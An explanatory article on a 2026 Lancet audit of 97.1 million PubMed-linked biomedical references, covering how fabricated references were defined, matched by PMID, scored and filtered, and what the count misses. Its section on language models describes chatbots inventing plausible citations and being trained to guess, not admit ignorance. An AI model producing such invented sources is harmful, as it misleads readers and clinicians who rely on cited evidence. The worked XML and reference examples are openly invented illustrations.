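# How the 2026 Lancet citation audit checked 97 million biomedical references

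## What the audit set out to measure

An audit published in The Lancet on 7 May 2026 checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and classed 4,046 as citing work that does not exist. Those references appeared in 2,810 of about 2.5 million papers, according to *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, a release from Columbia Nursing, the lead author's school. The share of papers with at least one such reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026).

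The lead author, Maxim Topaz, studies artificial intelligence in health care at Columbia University. He and four colleagues counted one narrow kind of fault, and readers can easily misread the total if they don't know which kind.

### Three ways a reference can fail

An author who cites a work in a scientific paper asserts that it exists, with the title, authors, journal and year given, and that it supports the sentence citing it. Readers depend on both claims being true. Walters and Wilder (2023) note in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* that an accurate citation gives evidence for a claim and lets the reader evaluate that evidence. In medicine the dependence extends further, because review authors pool trials, guideline panels rely on the reviews, and doctors rely on the guidelines. Topaz told Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating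 expert work*, that if the underlying study is fictional, everything built on it inherits the flaw.

The worst failure is citing a work that does not exist, which Topaz and colleagues call a fabricated reference. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) quotes their definition, in which the claimed title corresponds "to no existing publication." Nobody can search everything ever published, so in practice the term means only that the cited title matches no publication found in the databases the team searched.

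A reference error is a less serious fault. The publication is real, but the reference has a wrong identifier or incorrect details, and a determined reader can usually still find the work.

A reference can also be correct in every detail but not support what the author says. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, call this a quotation error and found 46 studies of it, covering 32,000 quotations. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations in medical journals contained a quotation error, and 11.9% a major one.

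The audit measures only fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues identified reference errors so they could exclude them, and they could not detect quotation errors, because finding one requires comparing the cited work with the sentence that cites it. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million checked, or about one in 24,000, so a reader of medical papers will encounter a misreported real source far more often than a fabricated one. Topaz and colleagues cite a finding that about one in four references in medical articles contains errors, as evidence that peer reviewers do not routinely check them. If that number comes from the quotation studies, as its size suggests, it describes errors that their audit could not detect.

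Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) because it gives a reference that carries a paper's conclusion the same weight as one made in passing. He also thinks AI-generated citations that are partly real but inaccurate, biased or incomplete are the bigger problem. He seems right about what matters most, but his criticism doesn't affect the accuracy of the count. There is also a case for checking first whether references exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) argues that, for AI research tools, tests of whether a cited web page supports a claim assume that the page exists, and so overstate reliability when 3–13% of the addresses are fabricated.

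The word "fabricated" also does not imply intent here, so it is not an accusation. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that research misconduct by definition involves intent, and that an author's institution decides whether misconduct occurred. Topaz believes that many of the references he found are honest mistakes.

### Where one looks a reference up

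Most false statements by chatbots are hard to check at scale. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* that references are an exception, because publishers and libraries keep authoritative records of published work. Five collections of such records matter for the audit.

PubMed is the free US index of biomedical literature. Its record of each article lists the title, authors, journal and usually an abstract, and has an identifying number called the PMID. Health sciences librarians Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026) describe PubMed as the best-known medical literature database in the country in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*. Its sister archive, PubMed Central (PMC), holds the full text of papers. The audit examined papers from the PMC Open Access subset, the part of that archive whose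 licences permit reuse and bulk download.

The other three also cover fields outside medicine. Crossref is an agency where publishers in all fields register DOIs, the permanent identifiers of publications, and it stores the title, authors and other details that publishers deposit with each one. OpenAlex is an open catalogue of scholarly works, with broader coverage of open-access papers and preprints. Google Scholar is a search engine that indexes articles, books, theses and reports from across the web, so it can find some works that no agency has registered. In ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026), Topaz said that these three and PubMed together cover more than 250 million works, and that the core of the method is asking them a yes-or-no question: "Does this paper exist or not?"

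A valid identifier doesn't prove that a reference is real. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* describes an experiment in which the chatbot model GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 fabricated citations, and 21 of those DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects. A checker therefore has to compare the title in the reference with the title in the record the identifier leads to. The audit did this only for references with a PMID, which limited what it could find.

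### How a reference to nothing gets written

A large language model is a program that learns, from a very large body of text, which strings of words are probable. It easily learns the rigid form of references. Their content is harder to learn, because no one can deduce from a topic alone who published on it, in which volume and on which pages.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why language models generate errors. They start from a simpler task, in which a classifier must decide whether a plausible string is valid or an error. Half the test strings are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as this classifier if every string it gives a probability above some threshold is counted as valid. They prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice its rate of misclassifying strings. Where facts follow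 no pattern, the classifier has no basis for judging facts it has not seen, so the model will generate errors even if its training text contained none. They conclude that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training.

Extending this from birthdays to references requires only a small inference. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong titles. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) also provides direct evidence that repetition in the training text matters. It tested GPT-4.1 on computer science papers, and the model reproduced the details of papers with more than about 1,000 citations almost word for word but did worse on less-cited ones, which are the great majority of papers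 in any field.

Later training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know," but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often teaches the model to guess instead. Most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know," so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance.

When a language model gets a reference wrong, it has usually distorted something real. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) compared 69,557 citations from ten models with records in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Of those that failed the test, 58.3% were probably real papers that narrowly missed the threshold for a match, 31% looked like corrupted versions of real titles, and only 6% resembled nothing at all. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) found similar distortions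 in orthopaedics, with titles that merged two similar studies and author lists that included names from related work. Such references are hard to spot because they resemble real ones. In the audit's most striking case, 18 of the 30 references checked in a 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique were fabricated. According to CIDRAP, each fabricated reference fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as its authors.

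A fabricated reference can enter a manuscript in several ways. An author may write a statement and then ask a chatbot for a citation to support it, which is how Topaz explained the problem to CBS News in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*. An author may half remember a real paper and ask the model to format the reference, a possibility that the organisers of the AI conference NeurIPS raised in a statement to Fortune (2026). Fabricated references may also be left over from drafting. One author told Retraction Watch that each AI-assisted revision of her draft had added nonexistent sources, that she had kept some of them to verify later, and that she then submitted the wrong draft.

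None of this requires a dishonest author, and authors can also be dishonest without using a language model. Long before chatbots, Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, warned that the sources cited in medical papers are "occasionally even imaginary," a remark that opens *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*. Paper mills, the organised form of the problem, are companies that produce fake papers and publish them under the names of paying customers. According to *Fake paper identification in the pool of withdrawn and rejected manuscripts*, customers buy these papers because of pressure to publish, lack of time or the prospect of career benefits.

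The evidence that paper mills invent references is weaker than the evidence that they choose bad ones. *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology* found that fake papers cited more retracted work than genuine papers did, but those citations were to real papers. Topaz and colleagues report one suggestive cluster of 11 papers in a single surgical journal in 2025, with the same two core authors and 15 fabricated references on subjects as far apart as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. A mill may also use a chatbot, so the causes overlap. Practical Neurology notes that the audit could not separate them, and Topaz told Bove that AI did not generate all of the fabricated references he found.

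### From chatbot tests to the published record

Before the audit, most measurements of fabricated references came from asking a chatbot for references and looking them up. Topaz and colleagues cite earlier estimates that 30–69% of the references models generate in biomedical contexts are fabricated. That range is now out of date, as it reflects tests of early versions of ChatGPT, many of them small. Walters and Wilder list one test that found 69% of 59 medical references fabricated and another that found 64% of 343 in radiology. *Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature*, a 2023 test in kidney medicine, found 192 of 610 fabricated (31%), near the bottom of the range. One medical test in Walters and Wilder's list found 17% of 178 fabricated, well below the range.

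Newer figures depend heavily on the model and on whether it can search the web.

| Test | Set-up | Share fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* | Three models, March 2026, search disabled, 300 references on neurocritical care | 28.3% overall; 8%, 27% and 50% by model |
| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, early 2026, search available, 2,736 references on orthopaedics | 7.13% |

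The two rows are not directly comparable because the models, topics and definitions differ. Bernstein and colleagues also counted real studies missing from PubMed as fabricated, which raises their figure. Smaller errors persisted even with search, and only 49% of the references in their study were correct in every detail. Naser's figure of 39.4% for biomedical references is higher than the figure in either row, but it includes the probable near-matches. If those make up the same share in biomedicine as in his whole sample, removing them leaves about 16%.

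All of these numbers describe what a chatbot produces on request. An author, an editor and usually two or three reviewers handle a paper before it is published, and any of them might catch a fabricated reference. Topaz told 林 (2026) in a Chinese newspaper interview, *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, that nobody had counted how many fabricated references get past all of them, and that his team set out to count them.

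He had a personal reason to wonder. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal and had checked the references himself, because he knew that such tools invent sources. The journal's editor still queried one reference, and the paper turned out not to exist. The chatbot had added it. "I was mortified," he told CBS News, adding that he had studied AI for 15 years. His account seems slightly at odds with one of Naser's results. When ten models were asked 3,030 questions without any request for sources, they produced no formal citations. This is probably because a model is more likely to add references when it edits a manuscript already full of them than when it answers a bare question.

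The four co-authors are Nir Roguin, a physician at Tel Aviv Sourasky Medical Center and Ben-Gurion University; Pallavi Gupta and Zhihong Zhang of Columbia's School of Nursing; and Laura-Maria Peltonen, a health researcher at the University of Eastern Finland, which published its own account, *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. Topaz told 林 that the work needed clinical knowledge to tell an ordinary mistake from a fabricated reference, and data science to check so many references.

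They published the result as a research letter, a format that The Lancet uses for short, usually preliminary findings and sends to outside reviewers. It reports new data rather than gathering existing studies, so it is not a systematic review, although CIDRAP calls it one. The letter is three pages long, which leaves little room to describe the methods. Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity at Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, called the findings "serious" but told Retraction Watch that "we are lacking considerable details about the methods." In her view, confidence in the audit depends less on the headline number than on how the team designed and validated the system and found and corrected its errors.

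## Which papers and references were checked

The audit started with 2,471,758 papers in the PMC Open Access subset, published between 1 January 2023 and 18 February 2026. HealthDay (2026) reports that Topaz's team extracted 125,615,773 references from the full text of those papers and kept only those with a PMID, about 97.1 million. The other 23% were not checked. The averages and the last row below are calculated from these totals.

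| Step | Number | Average per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the corpus | 2,471,758 | |
| References extracted | 125,615,773 | 50.8 |
| References with a PMID (checked) | 97.1 million (77%) | 39.3 |
| References without a PMID (excluded) | 28.5 million (23%) | 11.5 |

Accounts of the audit, including Columbia Nursing's release, describe the 97.1 million references as "verified." This means only that they were checked, and the total includes the 4,046 fabricated references.

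Excluding references without PMIDs also affects what the audit can show about a single paper. The urinary surgery paper with 18 fabricated references out of 30 may well have a longer reference list, since the 30 are only the references the team checked. If all of a paper's fabricated references lacked PMIDs, the audit counted that paper as clean.

### What a reference looks like to a program

PMC stores papers as XML, a text format that uses labels called tags to mark what each piece of text is. The National Library of Medicine (NLM) runs both PubMed and PMC through its National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). According to NCBI (2013), publishers submit the tagged text of each article, and PMC converts it to a common format.

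PMC checks these files, but its staff do not correct them. Programs test whether the tags follow the rules, and staff compare a portion of the articles with the published version and send any errors back to the publisher. In *How many hamsters does it take?* (2017), an account of this work, PMC team member Beck notes that automatic tests of the XML cannot reveal inaccurate content. The checks are meant to ensure a faithful copy of what the journal published, so a fabricated reference that appeared in the journal should pass all of them.

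The example below follows the pattern of a sample reference from NLM, but the paper, the journal and the PMID are all invented.

```xml
<ref id="B14">
  <label>14</label>
  <element-citation publication-type="journal">
    <person-group person-group-type="author">
      <name><surname>Marlow</surname><given-names>T</given-names></name>
      <name><surname>Okafor</surname><given-names>B</given-names></name>
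    </person-group>
    <article-title>Early walking after ankle surgery in older adults</article-title>
    <source>Journal of Invented Surgery</source>
    <year>2021</year>
    <volume>12</volume>
    <fpage>301</fpage>
    <lpage>308</lpage>
    <pub-id pub-id-type="pmid">99999999</pub-id>
  </element-citation>
</ref>
```

The audit used XML, in which tags mark where a reference's title begins and ends, so it largely avoided the errors that arise when programs have to guess this from a PDF. Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five reference-checking tools in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* and found that inaccurate extraction from PDFs was a common weakness.

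The last line of the reference, tagged `pub-id`, holds the PMID. Without that line, the team would have excluded the reference, even if the rest was complete.

Real files do not always tag references as fully as this example does. NLM's *Two Citation Styles* advises publishers to tag as many details of a journal reference as possible, but the tagging rules do not require it. HealthDay does not explain how the team handled references that had a PMID but no tagged title.

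### PMID only, or PMID or DOI?

Accounts of the audit differ on which references the team kept. Badalova and Mayr write that it checked references "with a DOI or PubMed ID." HealthDay and Practical Neurology mention only the PubMed ID. Accepting either identifier would have let in many more works that PubMed does not cover, such as books and conference papers.

The PMID-only version has better support. Two accounts give it independently, and Practical Neurology also lists the exclusion of references without PMIDs as a limitation of the audit, which would make little sense if a DOI had been enough for inclusion.

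The other version may come from a later step. According to CIDRAP, the team retrieved the record for each reference's identifier from PubMed and Crossref. Crossref is organised by DOI, but PubMed's data link PMIDs to DOIs, and *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) used PubMed to match them. The team could therefore have selected references by PMID and still looked up the matching Crossref records. This is an inference, as CIDRAP does not describe the step in that much detail.

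### How a paper that does not exist gets a PMID

The team excluded references without a PMID, so all 4,046 fabricated references had one. PubMed assigns PMIDs only to records of actual publications, so these PMIDs must have belonged to other publications.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in their follow-up study, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They report that the references flagged in the audit combined believable titles of nonexistent papers with the identifiers of unrelated papers. They do not explain how this happened, but there are two likely causes.

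A chatbot may have made up the number along with the rest of the reference. A PMID is a number of up to eight digits, and PubMed held 39,994,988 records at the start of 2026, according to *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* If the highest PMID in use is only a little above the count of records, most numbers below about 40 million belong to a paper, so a made-up PMID will usually lead to a real one.

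Language models do produce such mismatches. In the follow-up study, Topaz and colleagues gave 26 models passages from biomedical papers with one reference removed, and asked for the full reference, including a PMID or DOI. One model gave the exact title of a real study on fat tissue and the heart, with the PMID of a paper on orthodontics. Another gave the correct title of an immunotherapy paper with the identifier of an economics paper. A model could just as easily attach a wrong identifier to an invented title.

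However, the models in that study gave identifiers because the researchers asked for them. An author who wants a reference in a journal's usual style has little reason to request a PMID. Evidence from other fields suggests that fabricated references seldom include a working identifier. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classified 100 fabricated citations in NeurIPS 2025 conference papers by their main fault, which in only 4 cases was a valid identifier that led to an unrelated paper. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) found that models often left out the DOI or wrote "n/a" under one set of instructions, and occasionally made up invalid DOIs under others. This evidence is indirect because neither result is about PMIDs, but it makes the chatbot an unlikely source for most of the PMIDs.

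The other route is automatic matching, in which software compares the details of a reference with PubMed's records and attaches the PMID of the closest one. Authors are unlikely to have typed in 97 million PMIDs by hand, so software probably added the great majority of them, to both real and fabricated references.

Publishers have tools for this. Inera, a company that makes editing software for publishers, explains in *PubMed Reference Checking & Correction* that its program can link each reference to its PubMed record, fill in missing details and correct mismatches. The link identifies the record by its PMID, so a publisher could easily pass the number on to PMC. Inera says the program also warns the user about significant discrepancies. If it warned about a fabricated reference, an editor may have seen the warning and let the reference through.

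Another of the company's tools, Edifix, finds PMIDs by what Inera calls "fuzzy matching." It compares the authors, title, journal, volume, issue, page and date with PubMed's records. For journal articles, it accepts a less exact match on the title and authors, and it tolerates some wrong or missing details if most of the others match exactly. This is sensible for genuine references, because authors often get a word of a title wrong, and the journal, volume and page are usually enough to identify the article. But it can also match a fabricated reference to a real article's PMID, because the journal, volume and page may be real even though the title is not.

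NLM's Batch Citation Matcher, which returns PMIDs for many references at once, takes the journal, year, volume, first page and author, according to Jessica Chan of NCBI. It has no field for the title, so an invented title cannot prevent a match.

If the journal in the invented reference above were real and a different article began on page 301 of volume 12, a program that searched mainly by journal, volume and page would find that article and attach its PMID to the reference. The reference would then enter the audit with a real PMID and the title of a paper that doesn't exist.

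PMC has also linked references to PubMed almost since it began. Beck and Sequeira (2002), in *PubMed Central (PMC)*, say that PMC adds links from an article's references to the corresponding PubMed abstracts. In *References for Articles Archived in PubMed Central can be Displayed in PubMed* (2005), NLM announced that readers could display the works an article cites as a list of PubMed records. By 2013, NCBI was running a program that searched the text of PMC's articles for references to other articles and rechecked each article about every two months. NLM's tagging advice also names PMC and Crossref as services that might turn a tagged reference into a link.

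These documents do not show whether PMC writes the PMIDs it finds into the XML files that people download. NCBI says it keeps the results of its text search in a separate database, and the website combines them with the article when a reader opens it. Another table in PMC's database stores the identifiers of cited works, but NCBI does not say whether those identifiers reach the downloadable files. Publishers and PMC both match references to PubMed automatically, and it is unclear which of them supplied the PMIDs that the audit relied on.

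The team's data could probably show how often a wrong PubMed record came from software matching and how often it came from a number that a chatbot made up. A record matched by software should share the reference's journal, volume or page, while a made-up number could lead to any record in PubMed. The description "unrelated papers" fits both cases, since two articles in the same journal can have nothing to do with each other.

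### What the excluded references may hide

A commenter on the Retraction Watch article called the total of 4,046 "almost certainly a massive undercount" and argued that the most blatant fakes are probably in the excluded 23%. The commenter added that faulty matching software at the publisher or PMC probably assigned many of the PMIDs on the fakes that the team did find.

The commenter's example was a 2025 article in a materials science journal with at least nine references that looked invented. One listed the placeholder names "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as authors, and all nine had DOIs that led nowhere. A search for those two names together in reference lists had turned up this article and more than 300 other suspicious ones. This is a comment on a news article and nobody appears to have checked its figures, but the argument can be tested against the documentation.

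According to its documentation, Edifix can find a PMID only if it can parse the reference, if PubMed indexes the cited work, and if the PubMed record has enough details in common with the reference. A crude fabrication whose journal, volume and page match no PubMed record should fail the last condition, so it would get no PMID and never reach the audit. A fabrication that uses the volume and page of a real article is much more likely to get one. If other matching programs work similarly, the PMID requirement selects the more convincing fabrications.

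That would also affect one of the team's own observations. According to CIDRAP, the fabricated references the team found were correctly formatted, specific to the topic and attributed to real researchers, with plausible dates. This may be true of most fabricated references in medicine, but the audit was more likely to pick up references of this kind, so the observation is weak evidence about how convincing the others are.

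The commenter's example is less helpful because the materials science article is not in PMC, and the audit would have missed it under any rule about identifiers. It shows that crude fabrications get into print, but not how many of them are among the 28.5 million excluded references (the commenter's figure was about 25 million).

Most of those 28.5 million references are probably real. PubMed does not index books, and Inera says references to them usually get no PMID. Medical papers also routinely cite websites, government reports, theses, software and articles in journals that PubMed does not cover, and these references should usually lack PMIDs too. Some references to real medical articles will also lack a PMID because their details were too garbled to match. Neither HealthDay nor Practical Neurology breaks down the 23%, but 11 or 12 references without a PMID per paper do not seem suspicious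 in themselves.

The team found about 4.2 fabricated references for every 100,000 it checked. If the excluded references had the same rate, they would contain roughly 1,200 more. Their rate would have to be at least 3.4 times as high for them to contain more than the 4,046 already found.

It could easily be that high. A real medical article usually has a PMID for the software to find, but a fabricated reference gets one only by mistake or invention. If, purely for illustration, one in four fabricated references had a PMID and the check itself made no errors, the 4,046 would imply about 16,000 fabricated references in the same papers, about 12,000 of them in the excluded part. None of the accounts of the audit gives the real proportion. Still, the commenter is very likely right that the audit undercounts, and audits that search by title without requiring a PMID have found far more.

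There is still a good argument for requiring a PMID. It gives the program a specific record to compare with the reference, so the program needs to search more widely only when the two disagree. Without a PMID, the program has to search for every title, and it can't tell a real work that is missing from the databases from a fabricated one. Badalova and Mayr used 104 references to test five tools that do not depend on PMIDs. The tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 sound references.

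Even a far better tool that wrongly flagged only 1% of these 28.5 million references would produce 285,000 false alarms, about 70 times the number of fabricated references found in the whole audit. By excluding all 28.5 million, the team probably missed many real cases, but the cases they reported are much easier to trust.

### Open-access papers only

The audit covered only papers in the PMC Open Access subset, a narrower group than the "PubMed-indexed papers" in Retraction Watch's headline. Everything in PMC is free to read, but the subset excludes papers under ordinary copyright, which made up most of the archive when NCBI described it in 2013. The audit also left out every paper that is not in PMC, including much of what subscription journals publish.

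The team checked only open-access articles, so its data can't show whether fabricated references are more or less common in subscription-only papers. Another reader raised this limit after Topaz told Retraction Watch that fabricated references are concentrated "disproportionately among large open access journals and publishers." But the team could compare publishers within the dataset, and it reports that one publisher's rate was more than fourteen times that of the most selective journals. That comparison supports Topaz's remark as a description of the papers his team examined.

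It is harder to judge whether the restriction makes the rate too high or too low for medicine as a whole. Beck writes that predatory publishers, which charge authors fees without providing proper editing or review, try very hard to get into PMC because it also gets them into PubMed. If some succeed, they could push the rate up. But PMC screens for them by reviewing the editorial policies and published articles of journals that NLM does not already index in MEDLINE, its selective list of medical journals. It also tests at least 50 sample articles from each new title. Many weak journals and the papers they publish never get in.

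The medical literature as a whole must contain at least as many fabricated references as the Open Access subset, because it includes that subset. The share of papers affected could be higher or lower in the literature as a whole.

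## How a reference was judged fabricated

The audit's system compared each of the 97.1 million references with the publication its PMID belongs to and searched for the cited title elsewhere only if the two did not match. CIDRAP gives the fullest account of the procedure. Badalova and Mayr list the methods in much the same order and add language model screening after the automatic filters. Together, the two accounts give six steps.

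| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the record | The reference's identifier | The PubMed and Crossref records behind it |
| 2. Compare | The reference and the record | A similarity score, with poor matches flagged |
| 3. Filter by fixed rules | Flagged references | The same list without mismatches caused by faulty parsing |
| 4. Filter by language model | What remains | Likely fabrications, without mere differences of format |
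| 5. Search four databases | The titles of likely fabrications | A matching work, or none |
| 6. Classify | The search result | "Fabricated reference" or "reference error" |

The accounts give only the first and last numbers in this sequence, 97.1 million and 4,046. They don't report how many references the comparison flagged or how many each filter removed.

Practical Neurology's account could mean that the team looked up all 97.1 million references in all four databases. CIDRAP puts the search after the filters, which is more likely because 97 million Google Scholar searches would be an enormous job. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references from four archives and also left Google Scholar until last, when only 1.54% remained unmatched.

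Three invented references will show what each step does.

- **The blood pressure reference** is correct in every detail.
- **The vitamin D reference** cites a paper that exists, but the author has shortened its title and the PMID is wrong. The full title is "Vitamin D supplementation and the risk of falls in nursing home residents: a randomised controlled trial."
- **The ankle reference** is the fabricated one from the XML example above. Suppose that matching software has given it the PMID of an article that starts on the same page of the same volume.

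### Fetching the record and scoring the match

Errors are unlikely in the first step because each PMID belongs to one record. The system fetches the cited paper's record for the blood pressure reference and the records of unrelated papers for the other two, but it cannot detect those mismatches at this stage.

Some PMIDs may lead to no record, for example if a chatbot made up a number higher than any in use. The accounts do not cover how the system handled these. Topaz and colleagues later described the flagged references as having identifiers that lead to unrelated papers, which suggests that PMIDs with no record were either rare or left out.

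A correct record can also look wrong. PubMed lists non-English articles under English translations of their titles, so a reference that cites a German article by its German title may share no words with the main title in its record.

In the second step, the system scores how similar the reference and the record are. It can't simply require identical titles, because a missing comma or a British spelling would then count as a mismatch. One standard measure is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words that two titles share by the number of different words in both titles together:

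J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of words in the two titles. A ∩ B contains the words that appear in both, A ∪ B contains the words that appear in at least one, and the vertical bars mean the number of words in a set. The score is 0 if the titles have no words in common and 1 if they use exactly the same words.

| Reference | Cited title | Title in the record behind the PMID | Score |
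|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | Home blood pressure monitoring in pregnancy | Home blood pressure monitoring in pregnancy | 6/6 = 1 |
| Vitamin D | Vitamin D and falls in nursing home residents | Sleep and mood in night-shift nurses | 2/12 = 0.17 |
| Ankle | Early walking after ankle surgery in older adults | Wound infection after hernia repair in older adults | 4/12 = 0.33 |

With a threshold of, say, 0.8, the blood pressure reference passes and needs no further checking. The other two score well below that, so the system flags them. The ankle reference scores higher than the vitamin D reference, even though only the vitamin D paper exists. The score measures how well a title matches one particular record, so it can't show whether the cited work exists.

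The results depend heavily on the threshold. Suppose the vitamin D reference had the right PMID. All eight words of its short title appear among the 16 different words of the full title, so the reference would score 0.5, and a threshold of 0.8 would flag it even though any reader could follow it. A threshold of 0.4 would let it through and still catch both wrong PMIDs. At 0.3, however, the ankle reference would pass as a match and get no further checks.

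Other measures would give different scores. Some count how many letters must change to turn one title into the other, which works better for misspellings but no better for a title cut in half. CIDRAP reports only that the team used "text-similarity scoring," and none of the independent accounts gives the measure or the threshold.

It is also unclear which details went into the score. CIDRAP writes that the system compared the record with the "claimed metadata," which could include the authors, journal and year as well as the title. This would matter for fabricated references that got their PMIDs from matching software, because the software would have chosen a record with the same journal, year and volume. If the score were a plain average of title, authors, journal, year and volume, the ankle reference would get 0.33 for the title, 0 for the authors and 1 for each of the others. Its overall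 score would be 0.67, twice its score on the title alone. A system that gave much weight to journal, year and volume would miss many of the fabrications that the PMID requirement lets in, so the title probably counted for most of the score.

### What one false alarm in 10,000 would do

Any threshold strict enough to catch fabricated references will also flag some sound ones. With this many references to check, even a tiny share of them is a large number. If the system wrongly flagged one reference in every 10,000, the result would be

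97,100,000 / 10,000 = 9,710 false flags,

or 2.4 times the 4,046 fabricated references that the team reported. Even if the system also found 4,046 real fabrications, about seven in ten of its flags would be wrong.

Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the project's hardest technical problem because the team had to separate fabrications from accidental errors and from ordinary habits such as shortening a title.

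Existing checking tools are far less accurate than needed. In Badalova and Mayr's test, HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms, but it still wrongly flagged 28% of the sound references, about 2,800 times the rate of one in 10,000. It also missed 15 of the 33 problematic references. RefChecker missed only one but wrongly flagged about half of the sound references. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the tools had no PMID to start from.

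If the team's reported precision of 91% is right, about 364 of the 4,046 references judged fabricated are not. That is one false alarm for every 267,000 references checked, far below one in 10,000.

A single comparison of titles is unlikely to be that accurate, but several checks in a row might be. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose the first comparison wrongly flags 1% of the references, or 971,000. If the fixed rules clear 90% of these, 97,100 remain, and if the language model clears 90% of the rest, 9,710 remain. A database search that finds 95% of those works would leave about 490 references wrongly flagged.

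The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that a genuine reference wrongly flagged by one check is no more likely than any other to be wrongly flagged by the next. In practice, some references are difficult for every check. For example, the rules, the language model and the search could all wrongly flag an article from a small regional journal if it was cited under the author's own translation of its title.

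Each check also loses some of the fabricated references. If the comparison, the two filters and the search each keep 95% of those that reach them, only 81% remain at the end. A later step can still clear a sound reference that one filter failed to clear, but no step recovers a fabricated reference that a filter cleared by mistake. The design therefore reduces false alarms but misses more fabrications, which makes the final count less complete. That seems a reasonable choice for an audit that reports faults in other people's papers.

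### Removing mismatches that mean nothing

The first filter applies fixed rules to the flagged references. Practical Neurology calls this stage "automated mismatch filters," but the accounts do not list the rules. Such rules usually deal with parsing artefacts, which are errors that arise when software splits a reference into its parts. For example, a title field may include the journal's name or end with a note such as "in Chinese." One version of a title may also have the Greek letter β where the other has "beta." A program can recognise these patterns without understanding the title.

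Faults like these are common. Zhao and colleagues searched for titles in an index built from two large catalogues, and 4.9% of their references had no match at first. When they inspected the failures by hand, most were non-academic references or titles that their software had extracted badly. After they removed the non-academic references and extracted the titles again, the share without a match fell to 1.54%. Their references came from a wider range of formats than the audit's tagged XML, so the audit probably had fewer parsing faults.

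Neither the vitamin D reference nor the ankle reference has a parsing fault, so both stay on the list.

A rule can also be too lenient and accept fabricated references. Comparing only the words before a colon would correctly match many shortened titles, but it would also accept an invented paper called "Heart failure in women: a ten-year follow-up" if the PMID happened to lead to a real paper whose title begins "Heart failure in women."

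### The language model's part

Fixed rules can't recognise every harmless difference, because authors shorten titles in unpredictable ways. The team therefore used a language model to "distinguish genuine fabrications from formatting discrepancies such as informally abbreviated titles", according to the letter as quoted by Retraction Watch.

If the vitamin D reference had the right PMID, the model could match its short title to the full title of the same trial and clear the reference. It could also match a German title to its English translation, even though the two have no words in common. But the PMID in the example is wrong and leads to a record about nurses' sleep, a mismatch that no difference of format could explain. The ankle reference also pairs a plausible title with an unrelated record. Unless its training text lets it identify the vitamin D trial, the model has no good way to tell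 which of the two papers exists, so both references should go on to the database search.

This assumes that the model was given the reference and the fetched record together, which would be the natural arrangement. The accounts don't describe the model's input, name, instructions or settings. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the team used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, to develop code and check grammar. Those tasks are separate from the filtering, so this doesn't identify the model that did it.

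These details would help in judging the result, because models differ in which references they let through. Zhao and colleagues warn that checking systems built on language models might introduce "model-specific biases" into an analysis. They used GPT-4o-mini themselves, but for a more limited task than the audit's model, which had to judge whether a reference was likely to be fabricated. GPT-4o-mini picked out the references that were probably not academic work, and they ran the titles of the rest through the ordinary search again.

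The most worrying mistake would be to take a fabricated title for an abbreviated one. Suppose the PMID on the ankle reference led to a real paper called "Walking ability one year after ankle surgery." A lenient model might treat the reference as a loose citation of this paper and clear it. Language models tend to generate titles that resemble real ones, so this mistake could be fairly common if the PMIDs lead to papers on the same subject. It should be rarer if, as Topaz and colleagues describe, the identifiers lead to unrelated papers. However, that description covers only the references that the system flagged, not any that the model wrongly cleared.

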